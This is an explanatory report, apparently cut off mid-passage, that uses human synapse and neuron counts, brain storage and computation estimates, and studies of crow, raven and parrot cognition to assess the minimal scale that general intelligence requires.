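# Brains and animal minds as evidence about the minimal scale of general intelligence

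## What a brain can show about how much scale intelligence needs

In this report, general intelligence means the ability of one system to learn and solve many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Brains are the oldest working examples. Biologists can count the nerve cells in a person, a crow or a bee and test what the animal can do. Each animal also learns from a limited amount of experience. Brains therefore provide evidence about whether general intelligence requires a very large system and a great deal of data. The minimal scale is the smallest size, amount of data or amount of computation with which some system could reach a given level of ability.

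A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, and its strength can change with learning. An artificial neural network loosely imitates this arrangement with simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. A parameter is a number in the network that training adjusts, most often the strength of one connection. People compare synapses to parameters because both are adjustable strengths. Training repeats three steps: the network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures the error, and a learning procedure shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, read and predict text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

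Much of the interest in brain size among AI researchers comes from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that ability grows mainly with the size of a network and the data and computation used to train it. Gwern (2020) argued for a strong version in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In this version, once engineers have a design they can enlarge, training ever larger copies will produce ever more sophisticated behavior, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims. The first is that the loss falls as a power law of training computation. Early measurements put the exponent between −0.07 and −0.35 depending on the task, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 15 to 55 percent. The second is that new abilities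 emerge as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this claim unfalsifiable as it stands, because its proponents do not predict which abilities will appear or when. Both claims concern what happens when people enlarge one kind of network. A brain is useful evidence about how small another kind of system could be, because it is a very different system that already works.

### What counts as general

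Breadth is the range of different tasks that one system handles. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses breadth to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human cognition into ten equally weighted domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

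Transfer is success on tasks unlike those a system has seen before. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging intelligence by skill at known tasks, since enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. At the low end of his scale, a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs sorts new photographs of them. Further up, a robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. At the top, a system handles tasks that share only abstract features with those it has seen before. Chollet counted humans and possibly other intelligent species as the only examples of this level at the time. The distinction between skill and transfer matters for animals because a species can have many inborn routines and still fail at anything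 its ancestors never faced.

Psychologists also use the term "general intelligence" for a pattern in test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor is the single dimension that best summarizes those correlations, and it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that this is a statistical regularity, and that attributing it to a single mental capacity is a further hypothesis, which several theories reject. He ran the same analysis on 19 language models and found that one dimension explained 90 percent of the variation across five benchmarks. He notes that this is partly because the models were released at different times, and later models are better at everything. A g factor describes how members of a group differ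 from each other. Researchers have reported one in mice, and it would be there whether mice could do a great deal or very little. An argument about minimal scale has to start from the tasks an animal can do, so it needs evidence of breadth and transfer, which a g factor doesn't provide.

Some researchers deny that even humans are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, describe human intelligence as specialized for survival in the physical world. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but has no chance against an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must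 specialize to some degree, but holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. People also disagree about whether machines are generally intelligent yet. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers, two of them philosophers, argued in *Nature* that present AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". These disagreements matter less for estimates of scale than they seem to, because a brain is evidence about the tasks its owner performs, whether or not we call that range of tasks general intelligence.

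### Capacity, data and computation

"Scale" can refer to three different quantities. Capacity is how much a system can hold, usually measured by its number of synapses or parameters. Data is the experience it learns from. Computation is the number of operations it performs over a lifetime or a training run.

By a simple count, an adult human brain has at least a hundred times the capacity of the largest language models but has met at most a ten-thousandth as much language. These ratios come from rough figures in *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics. It gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain against 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters in the largest networks, and 10⁸ to 10⁹ words met by adulthood against about 10¹³ words or tokens of training text. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) treats data as a separate puzzle, since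 even a child who hears comparatively little speech can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. Counting synapses does not settle how much learning is needed for intelligence, which is Frank's question.

Running a system and training it can require different amounts of computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated only the computation needed for running, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. Training can take far more computation than running. One image classifier that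 Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to learn how. He also warns that a computer with enough operations per second may still have too little memory or access it too slowly.

Within limits, developers can trade parameters, data and computation against one another. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe DeepMind's finding that, for a fixed amount of computation, returns diminish if a developer puts too much of it into either parameters or data. A brain is one combination of the three that works. A network with the same capacity might fail if it had less experience, and more experience might make up for a smaller capacity.

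### From synapses to parameters

The reasoning that leads from a brain to a claim about machines usually goes by in a sentence. Written out, for capacity, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain brain has N synapses.
2. Its owner can do the tasks in some set T.
3. One synapse does the work of k parameters.
4. So some artificial network with about kN parameters can do T.

Anatomists supply N. Behavioral experiments supply T, and they have to rule out that the animal succeeded in a simpler way than claimed. Nobody has measured k, the exchange rate between synapses and parameters, and it may differ from task to task. Using k also assumes that a computer can do what neurons do, which Carlsmith grants at the outset. If an animal has a billion synapses and k is 1, a billion parameters are enough for whatever it can do. If k is 1,000, the argument shows only that a trillion are enough,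 and if k is 0.01, ten million are enough.

The conclusion is only that such a network is possible, whether or not anyone knows how to find it. Carlsmith similarly makes his estimates conditional on having the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

Let M be the smallest number of parameters with which any network can do T. The argument establishes an upper bound, M ≤ kN, because it shows that kN parameters are enough. Getting a lower bound from the same brain would require showing that M ≥ kN, meaning that no network with fewer than kN parameters can do T. One success does not show this, because the claim covers every possible design, including those nobody has tried. It would take the extra premise that this brain does T with nearly the least capacity that any design could manage.

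Chess shows that the size of the human brain can be a useless lower bound on the scale a task needs, even when it is a correct upper bound. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess at a superhuman level. The human brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses, which makes it about two million times larger if each synapse counts as one parameter. Whole-brain size overstates what a single task requires partly because much of a grandmaster's brain is busy with other things, such as smell, balance and speech. The small network also needs far more practice than a person does. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for Go, trained on about five million games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

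The extra premise has some support, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy and natural selection should trim what an animal does not need. But selection works on neurons, which are slow, and it rewards survival. Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, is a workaround for slow signals between neurons, which a chip would not need. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would beat humans at science. This possibility is speculative, but anyone who concludes from the human brain that intelligence requires that scale has to rule it out.

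Arguments for a true lower bound tend not to rely on evidence from brains. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once remarked that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes answers that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for anything to act like a human with only 16 megabytes of knowledge. He also finds it plausible, as another critic argues, that handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which already exceeds the chip's speed. These points apply to any system that faces the task, biological or not. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

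### Opposite conclusions from one count

People have used the human synapse count to argue both that today's networks are far too small and that a home computer is large enough. The physicists Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the first argument in *Physical Foundation Models*, which proposes hardware for enormous networks. Because the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and biological neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, they think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They question whether 10¹², about the size of the largest current models, would be enough, but do not claim to know how many are needed.

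Byrnes also assumes 100 trillion synapses, and estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. That is about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end graphics card. For computation, he allows about one operation for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals that pass through synapses every second. He gives a 75 percent probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

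The estimates differ mostly in k. The figures from Wright and colleagues correspond to 10, 10,000 and 10 million parameters per synapse. If one parameter stores eight bits, Byrnes's estimate corresponds to about one parameter per 10,000 synapses. These values of k span eleven orders of magnitude, although N is the same in every estimate.

They also differ in the direction of the inference. Even if a synapse is equivalent to 10,000 parameters, the argument shows only that 10¹⁸ parameters are enough for what people do. The suspicion that 10¹² are too few still depends on the unproved premise that brains are nearly as small as they could be. Some tasks allow a more direct test. Mordecki observes that language models already write programs and prove theorems, and they do so with roughly 10¹² parameters or fewer.

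Byrnes uses the brain to set an upper bound on the scale intelligence needs, which is the kind of bound this evidence supports, but his bound is only as reliable as his conversion from brain to computer. He says he offers no justification for one step, which cuts the computation by perhaps a factor of 100 on the grounds that a chip could run the brain's algorithms directly instead of simulating neurons. Even if a system that small can be intelligent, scale could still be an obstacle to building one. Gwern notes that small networks provably exist that perform as well as large ones, yet developers have to train the large ones to get that performance. A network large enough to hold an ability may therefore be too small to learn it by any known training method. Byrnes would accept much of this, since he is confident that AI on von Neumann's level needs important new ideas, and we can't estimate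 from synapse counts how hard those ideas are to find.

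## Counting neurons, synapses and storage in the human brain

Anatomists estimate the number of neurons and synapses in the human brain by counting cells and synapses in samples and scaling up. The samples come from very few people, and nobody has counted all the neurons or synapses in a whole brain one by one.

### Neurons

The most quoted figure, 86 billion neurons, comes from the isotropic fractionator. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the method. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, then test what share contain NeuN, a protein found in most neurons but not in other brain cells. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but they are too rare to change the total much.

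The alternative is stereology. Researchers slice the tissue, count the cells inside small boxes spaced at regular intervals, and divide the count by the fraction of the tissue that the boxes cover. This takes longer, but it preserves the anatomy, so they can see which region each cell belongs to. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* compares the two methods and describes the fractionator's totals as reliable, provided the stain identifies cells correctly.

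The figure of 86 billion neurons is an average from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group analyzed in 2009. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated from the published averages that the four counts were about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Four years later, another group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found that sex, age and brain weight did not clearly explain the difference. Among the women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. He concludes that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty matters little for arguments about scale, where estimates differ by powers of ten.

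Most of these neurons are outside the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives 16 billion for the cortex, 69 billion for the cerebellum and less than a billion for everything else. The cerebellum makes up only 10 percent of the brain's volume. The cortical figure is less certain than the total. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. If that variation isn't measurement error, some people function with roughly 60 to 70 percent of the average number of cortical neurons.

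### Synapses

Most sources say only that the human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each less than a thousandth of a millimeter across. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* traces some of these figures to their origins. Stereological studies found about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in total. Wikipedia had multiplied the same average by all 100 billion neurons in the brain to get 7 × 10¹⁴. This was probably a mistake, because most neurons are small cerebellar cells with only a handful of synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 1.64 × 10¹⁴, plus or minus 17 percent, as the most precise estimate for the neocortex.

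Electron microscopy provides a separate check. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps 1.05 cubic millimeters of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut the tissue into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometers thick, and photographed each one. Neural networks then traced the cells from slice to slice and marked the synapses. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes).

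The software found 149.9 million synapses. The team checked some of its work by hand and estimated that it had missed 11 percent of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35 percent of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. About 3 percent of the software's detections were false. The corrected total is about 153 million, or 146 million per cubic millimeter.

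AI Impacts quotes a neocortical volume of 1,006.5 cubic centimeters, or about a million cubic millimeters. Multiplying this by the fragment's synapse density gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which agrees well with the older counts. This is partly luck, because the volume probably includes white matter, the nerve fibers under the cortex, which has few synapses. If half of it is white matter, the result drops to about 7 × 10¹³. One fragment from one patient is too little evidence to resolve a factor of two, but it makes 10¹⁵ synapses in the cortex hard to believe.

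The same fragment contains 57,180 cells, but only 16,087 of them are neurons. Another 32,315 are glia, which support and insulate neurons, and about 8,100 belong to blood vessels. Counting all the cells as neurons would give 55 billion neurons for the whole cortex instead of 15 billion, and about 2,700 synapses per neuron instead of 9,500.

### How much a synapse can store

A synapse that can take only two strengths stores one bit, and each doubling of the number of distinguishable strengths adds another. The best-known measurement of that number comes from a study of rats, *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). The team looked for places where one neuron's output fiber makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals, so they should have the same strength, and any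 difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The team estimated strength from the volume of the spine head, the small bulge on which a synapse sits, because stronger synapses have larger heads.

They found 20 such pairs in three rats, all in the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. They set aside three pairs from an unusual triple contact. In the others, the standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3 percent of the mean, while spine heads in general varied 60-fold in volume. The number of distinguishable sizes that fit into this range is

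log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits. The 1.015 reflects a convention that two sizes count as distinct if an ideal observer can tell them apart 69 percent of the time. Requiring 76 percent leaves 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, misreports this result of 4.7 bits as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits. Researchers also disagree about the number. Carlsmith lists estimates from a quarter of a bit to five bits per synapse, and some experiments suggest that certain synapses have only two strengths. A neuron also can't read 4.7 bits from a single signal, because synapses often fail to transmit. Bartol and colleagues calculate that, at one pulse per second, reaching the precision they observed would take between 2 and 22 minutes of averaging.

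If the rat figure holds throughout the human cortex, 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each can store 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 88 terabytes. Assuming 10¹⁴ synapses and one bit each lowers the estimate for the brain to 12.5 terabytes. A network with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte.

Much larger figures usually include more than synaptic strengths. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, for example, estimates the storage needed to record the shape of every synapse. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a figure of 7.5 exabytes, or about 50,000 bytes per synapse. Describing a brain in that much detail can take far more storage than describing what the person has learned.

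Even 88 terabytes is a capacity, and it doesn't measure how much the brain actually stores. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting synaptic states gives an upper bound, which only an observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. A brain has to retrieve its memories through neurons firing. Some of its wiring also comes from genes or chance, and many synapses may store the same thing.

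Estimates of how much people learn are much smaller than estimates of the brain's capacity, and much less certain. Byrnes's ceiling of 12 gigabytes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is about a seven-thousandth of 88 terabytes. Language needs even less. By Mordecki's figures, a person meets at most about 10⁹ words by adulthood. At 16 bits per word, enough to pick one word out of 65,536, a verbatim record of them would take up two gigabytes. The senses deliver far more raw data than that, and nobody has measured how much of it stays. The terabyte in an artificial network is also a capacity, so comparing it with 12 gigabytes of human learning would understate the brain's relative storage.

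### Operations per second

Carlsmith's main estimate of the brain's computation multiplies three quantities:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

In the simplest model, a signal arriving at a synapse adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes one addition, so the low value is one operation. The high value allows for complications, such as how a signal's effect rises and fades. Carlsmith finds it plausible that learning fits into the same range and that other kinds of signaling add little. He is less sure how much computation goes into determining when a neuron fires.

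The firing rate estimates look low because they are based mostly on energy use. Carlsmith cites one estimate that an average of 1.8 pulses per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from patients often show averages of 0.5 to 4 per second, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. In the visual cortex of cats, more than 90 percent of neurons may be nearly silent.

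Estimates from before 2020 that use this method run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They differ mainly in the synapse count and the firing rate, which many authors put at around 100 per second. Carlsmith warns that their rough agreement is weak evidence, because they share one method and a flaw in it would affect them all. Another approach scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations per second, which he scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. There is also a physical upper limit, since at body temperature the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 10²² information-erasing operations per second.

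The largest differences come from how much of the biology is copied. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not a signal arrives, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. One that follows individual molecules would need about 10⁴³. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gets 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ by assuming that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the fastest their recovery time allows. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same formula gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

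Newer publications have mostly reused these numbers rather than made new measurements. Sharma takes 10¹⁶ from a published range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He attributes the spread to whether estimates count only the signals that cross synapses or also the processing in a neuron's branches and slower chemical signaling. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ to forecast how many AI systems might one day merit moral consideration. Byrnes argues for a lower figure and calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. One commenter accepted his count of signals but objected that graphics chips run such sparse activity very differently from neurons.

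Supercomputers have already simulated networks of this size. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that one earlier project ran 86 billion model neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses, about a third of the number in a human cortex, on 14,012 graphics processors. Such projects measure how fast a machine can update a very large network, but they don't test how much computation intelligence takes, because a network needs the right connection strengths as well as the right size.

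### The share of the brain that thinks

Whole-brain counts include the parts that control the body. The cerebellum seems the obvious part to subtract, since it has 80 percent of the neurons and much of its work is fine control of movement.

Elephant brains are evidence that cerebellar neurons add little to general intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, fewer than in the human cortex alone. If every neuron contributed equally to intelligence, elephants should be far more intelligent than people. The team suggests that the huge cerebellum may serve specialized senses and movements. These counts don't show that the human cerebellum contributes nothing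 to thought.

Leaving out the cerebellum removes most of the brain's neurons but hardly changes its synapse count. AI Impacts notes that the cerebellum's most common cells have only a handful of synapses each, while its large Purkinje cells have up to 200,000. With some 15 million Purkinje cells, the cerebellum has at most about 3 × 10¹² synapses, or 2 percent of the cortical total. The regions outside both the cortex and the cerebellum would add only another 10¹³, even at 10,000 synapses per neuron. By this count the whole brain has about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. AI Impacts gives a higher range, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, because it scales up from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume and energy.

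Seeing, hearing and moving the body also take up much of the cortex, and subtracting these areas from the total is harder to justify. Blind and paralyzed people reason as well as anyone else, so thinking does not depend on working eyes or limbs. But the areas that normally serve the eyes and limbs may still help with imagining a scene or planning an action, or may take on other work. People who live with one hemisphere provide a more direct test of how much cortex a person needs.

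Leaving out most of the cortex would change the comparison less than the choice of conversion factor k does. If only a twentieth of the cortex were responsible for general intelligence, the synapse count N would fall by a factor of 20, to about 7.5 × 10¹², which is still several times the parameter count of the largest networks. The estimates of k in use differ by a factor of a hundred billion.

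## Crows and parrots: many neurons in a small brain

Corvids (crows, ravens, rooks, jays and magpies) and parrots have brains that weigh between 1 and 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. Yet Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose conclude in *Why birds are smart* that these birds match great apes in planning, reasoning about causes and applying a learned rule to new tasks. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, and the forebrains of the two groups have evolved separately since. Birds are therefore a largely independent example of how much brain such abilities need.

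### How so many neurons fit

Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons with the isotropic fractionator, the detergent-based method that produced the estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. They found that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes corvids, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Lewis (2016) reports in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* that the study sampled 28 species and that the birds have four times as many neurons as rodents with brains of equal mass. The parrot brains weighed between 1.15 and 20.73 grams and contained 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons, according to MRCVSonline's *Parrot and songbird brains 'contain more neurons than primates'*. If the heaviest parrot brain also had the most neurons, it had about 150 million per gram, compared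 with about 60 million per gram in a human brain.

Birds also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals and its counterparts in birds. Using the same counts, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 pallial neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. The range of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons that Lewis gives for the pallium is for the whole brain. At the parrot ratio, a bird with 3.14 billion neurons would have at most about 1.9 billion in its pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues give 1.2 billion pallial neurons for ravens, 1.28 billion for the kea, a New Zealand parrot, and 7.4 billion for chimpanzees. A raven therefore has about a sixth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee, in a brain that weighs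 less than a fifteenth as much.

This density is possible because the cells are small. In many animals, neurons get larger as brains gain more of them, so the pallium's volume grows faster than its neuron count. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) points out that in songbirds, parrots and primates the average cell stays about the same size. A neuron's branches and fibers take up space, so a cell that connects mainly to its neighbors can be smaller than one that reaches across the brain. The pigeon forebrain is wired in this space-saving way, with many connections inside clusters of regions and a few densely connected hubs that link the clusters. *Bird brains* attributes the small cells to flight, which makes extra weight a disadvantage, and suggests that short distances may also speed up processing.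 Energy is less of an obstacle for birds than for mammals, because a pigeon's neurons use only about a third as much energy as a mammal's.

Small cells may have a disadvantage. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the mammalian cells whose long fibers connect distant parts of the cortex, and so would need more neurons to do the same computation. If that is right, a bird's neuron count overstates what a better-connected system would need. But Güntürkün and colleagues describe some long connections in birds, which run from the sensory areas of the pallium to the hippocampus and to regions that handle decisions and movement.

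### Association areas and four proposed requirements

Ströckens and colleagues asked where in the forebrain corvids keep their extra neurons. They took four birds from each of six species, sliced one hemisphere of each brain, cut the slices apart along visible boundaries and counted the neurons in each region. They were most interested in the mesopallium and nidopallium. These are association areas, which combine information from the senses and have little or no direct link to sense organs or muscles. Doubling the published averages gives these figures for both hemispheres:

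| Species | Weight of pallium (grams) | Neurons in pallium (millions) | Neurons in association areas (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.7 | 80 | 62 |
| Chicken | 0.9 | 124 | 91 |
| Ostrich | 15.0 | 416 | 248 |
| Hooded crow | 4.6 | 604 | 476 |
| Carrion crow | 4.3 | 672 | 544 |
| Rook | 4.2 | 817 | 660 |

The ostrich has the largest brain of any living bird, and its pallium weighs more than three times as much as a crow's, but it has only about half as many association neurons. The sample was small, so some of the differences are uncertain. Of the three corvid species, only rooks had significantly more pallial neurons than ostriches, although all three had significantly more in the mesopallium. The behavioral comparison is weaker because it rests only on the lack of any record of remarkable cognition in ostriches. Researchers have tested pigeons far more. Pigeons can learn surprisingly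 complex tasks, but they need more trials than corvids and more examples to learn an abstract rule, and they have trouble applying the rule to new material.

Güntürkün and colleagues use such counts in a proposal about what complex cognition requires. They list four features that corvids, parrots and great apes share:

1. A large number of association neurons in the pallium. Corvids have roughly as many as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, though chimpanzees have more elsewhere.
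2. A region that does the work of the prefrontal cortex. In birds this is the nidopallium caudolaterale, at the back of the forebrain, where some neurons respond to abstract rules and others to particular numbers of items, including zero.
3. A dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that carries feedback about successful actions, to the association areas.
4. Working memory that depends on short bursts of activity. Recordings from crows show bursts similar to those in monkeys.

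They argue that birds and mammals evolved these features separately, so the features may be hard to replace. They leave out a layered cortex because birds have layers only in their sensory areas and do much of their thinking elsewhere.

Güntürkün and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is speculative. It rests on evidence from two branches of the animal kingdom, and features can recur for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Crocodiles, for instance, have a small region like the nidopallium caudolaterale, with a dense dopamine supply. Güntürkün and colleagues also illustrate all four features with a pigeon brain. If pigeons have the last three, the number of association neurons is the only one of the four that could explain why crows learn faster. Size would then matter among brains with a similar design, but this would not tell us whether a machine needs any of the four features.

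### Ravens and apes on the same tests

Güntürkün and colleagues cite two reviews, one covering eight areas of cognition and the other 28, that found corvids, parrots and primates performing at similar levels. Such reviews combine results from different species and birds, so testing the same individuals on a range of tasks gives better evidence of breadth.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on nine physical and six social tasks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. One bird stopped taking part in the second round. The team adapted the tasks from a set that other researchers had given to chimpanzees and orangutans. In one task, the experimenter hid food under one of three cups, then switched the cups around. In another, the raven had to notice that a piece of cardboard was tilted because food lay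 under it. In others, it had to keep track of food added to a covered plate or work out which cup a person was trying to open.

The ravens did about as well as the apes on tasks involving quantities and people's intentions, and slightly worse on those involving causes and communication. They were clearly worse at tracking where objects were. In the team's statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly were about 4.5 times a raven's in the spatial tasks and 1.5 times in the causal ones. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food, but did not test this. The ravens' scores barely changed between 4 and 16 months of age.

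Monkeys do nearly as well as apes on this set of tasks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes the same tests with macaques and baboons, and Pika and colleagues note that chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial tasks and tool use. The ravens' ape-level results therefore don't show that ravens and apes share an ability monkeys lack.

Pika and colleagues describe a study in which four species of parrot mostly performed no better than chance on the same tests. This is weak evidence that they lack the abilities, because parrots had passed similar hidden-object tests before. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* suggests that choosing a cup by touching it with the beak may make it hard for a parrot to resist touching the wrong one. A bird that gets food half the time by guessing may also have little reason to pay attention.

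Results also depend on how a test is scored. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that great green macaws passed 59 percent of trials in a test of self-control when any touch of the apparatus counted as a failure, and 77 percent when only touches aimed at the food counted. A bird's successes matter more than its failures for setting an upper bound on the scale an ability requires, provided the successes reflect that ability.

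### Planning for a later tool

Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether animals plan. Jays store food for the next morning, but this could be a specialized instinct. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore used two tasks that ravens do not normally face in the wild. Five captive ravens took part, four in each task. In one task, the birds had five trials to learn that a certain stone opened a box of food. In the other, they had 35 trials to learn to trade a token for food.

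The experimenters then removed the box or the trader. An hour later, in a different place, they offered each raven a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The raven had to choose the useful object and keep it until the box or the trader came back. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat immediately. The table shows how often the ravens chose the useful object.

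| Experiment | Wait before use | Food on the tray | Stone | Token | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| 4 | None | Yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ravens did not always use what they had chosen, and in the first experiment they traded 78 percent of their tokens. Every raven chose correctly on its first trial in each task, which Kabadayi and Osvath take as evidence that the birds were not acting out of habit. When the tray held food but no stone or token, the ravens always took the food. One bird found a way to open the box without the stone, so the researchers left her out of the remaining stone trials. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as apes do and can apply the skill to unrelated problems.

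A simpler explanation is that the stone and the token had become attractive in themselves. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this idea with a simulated animal that learns from rewards but cannot imagine the future. When the animal performs behavior B in situation S and reaches situation S′, it updates two memories:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

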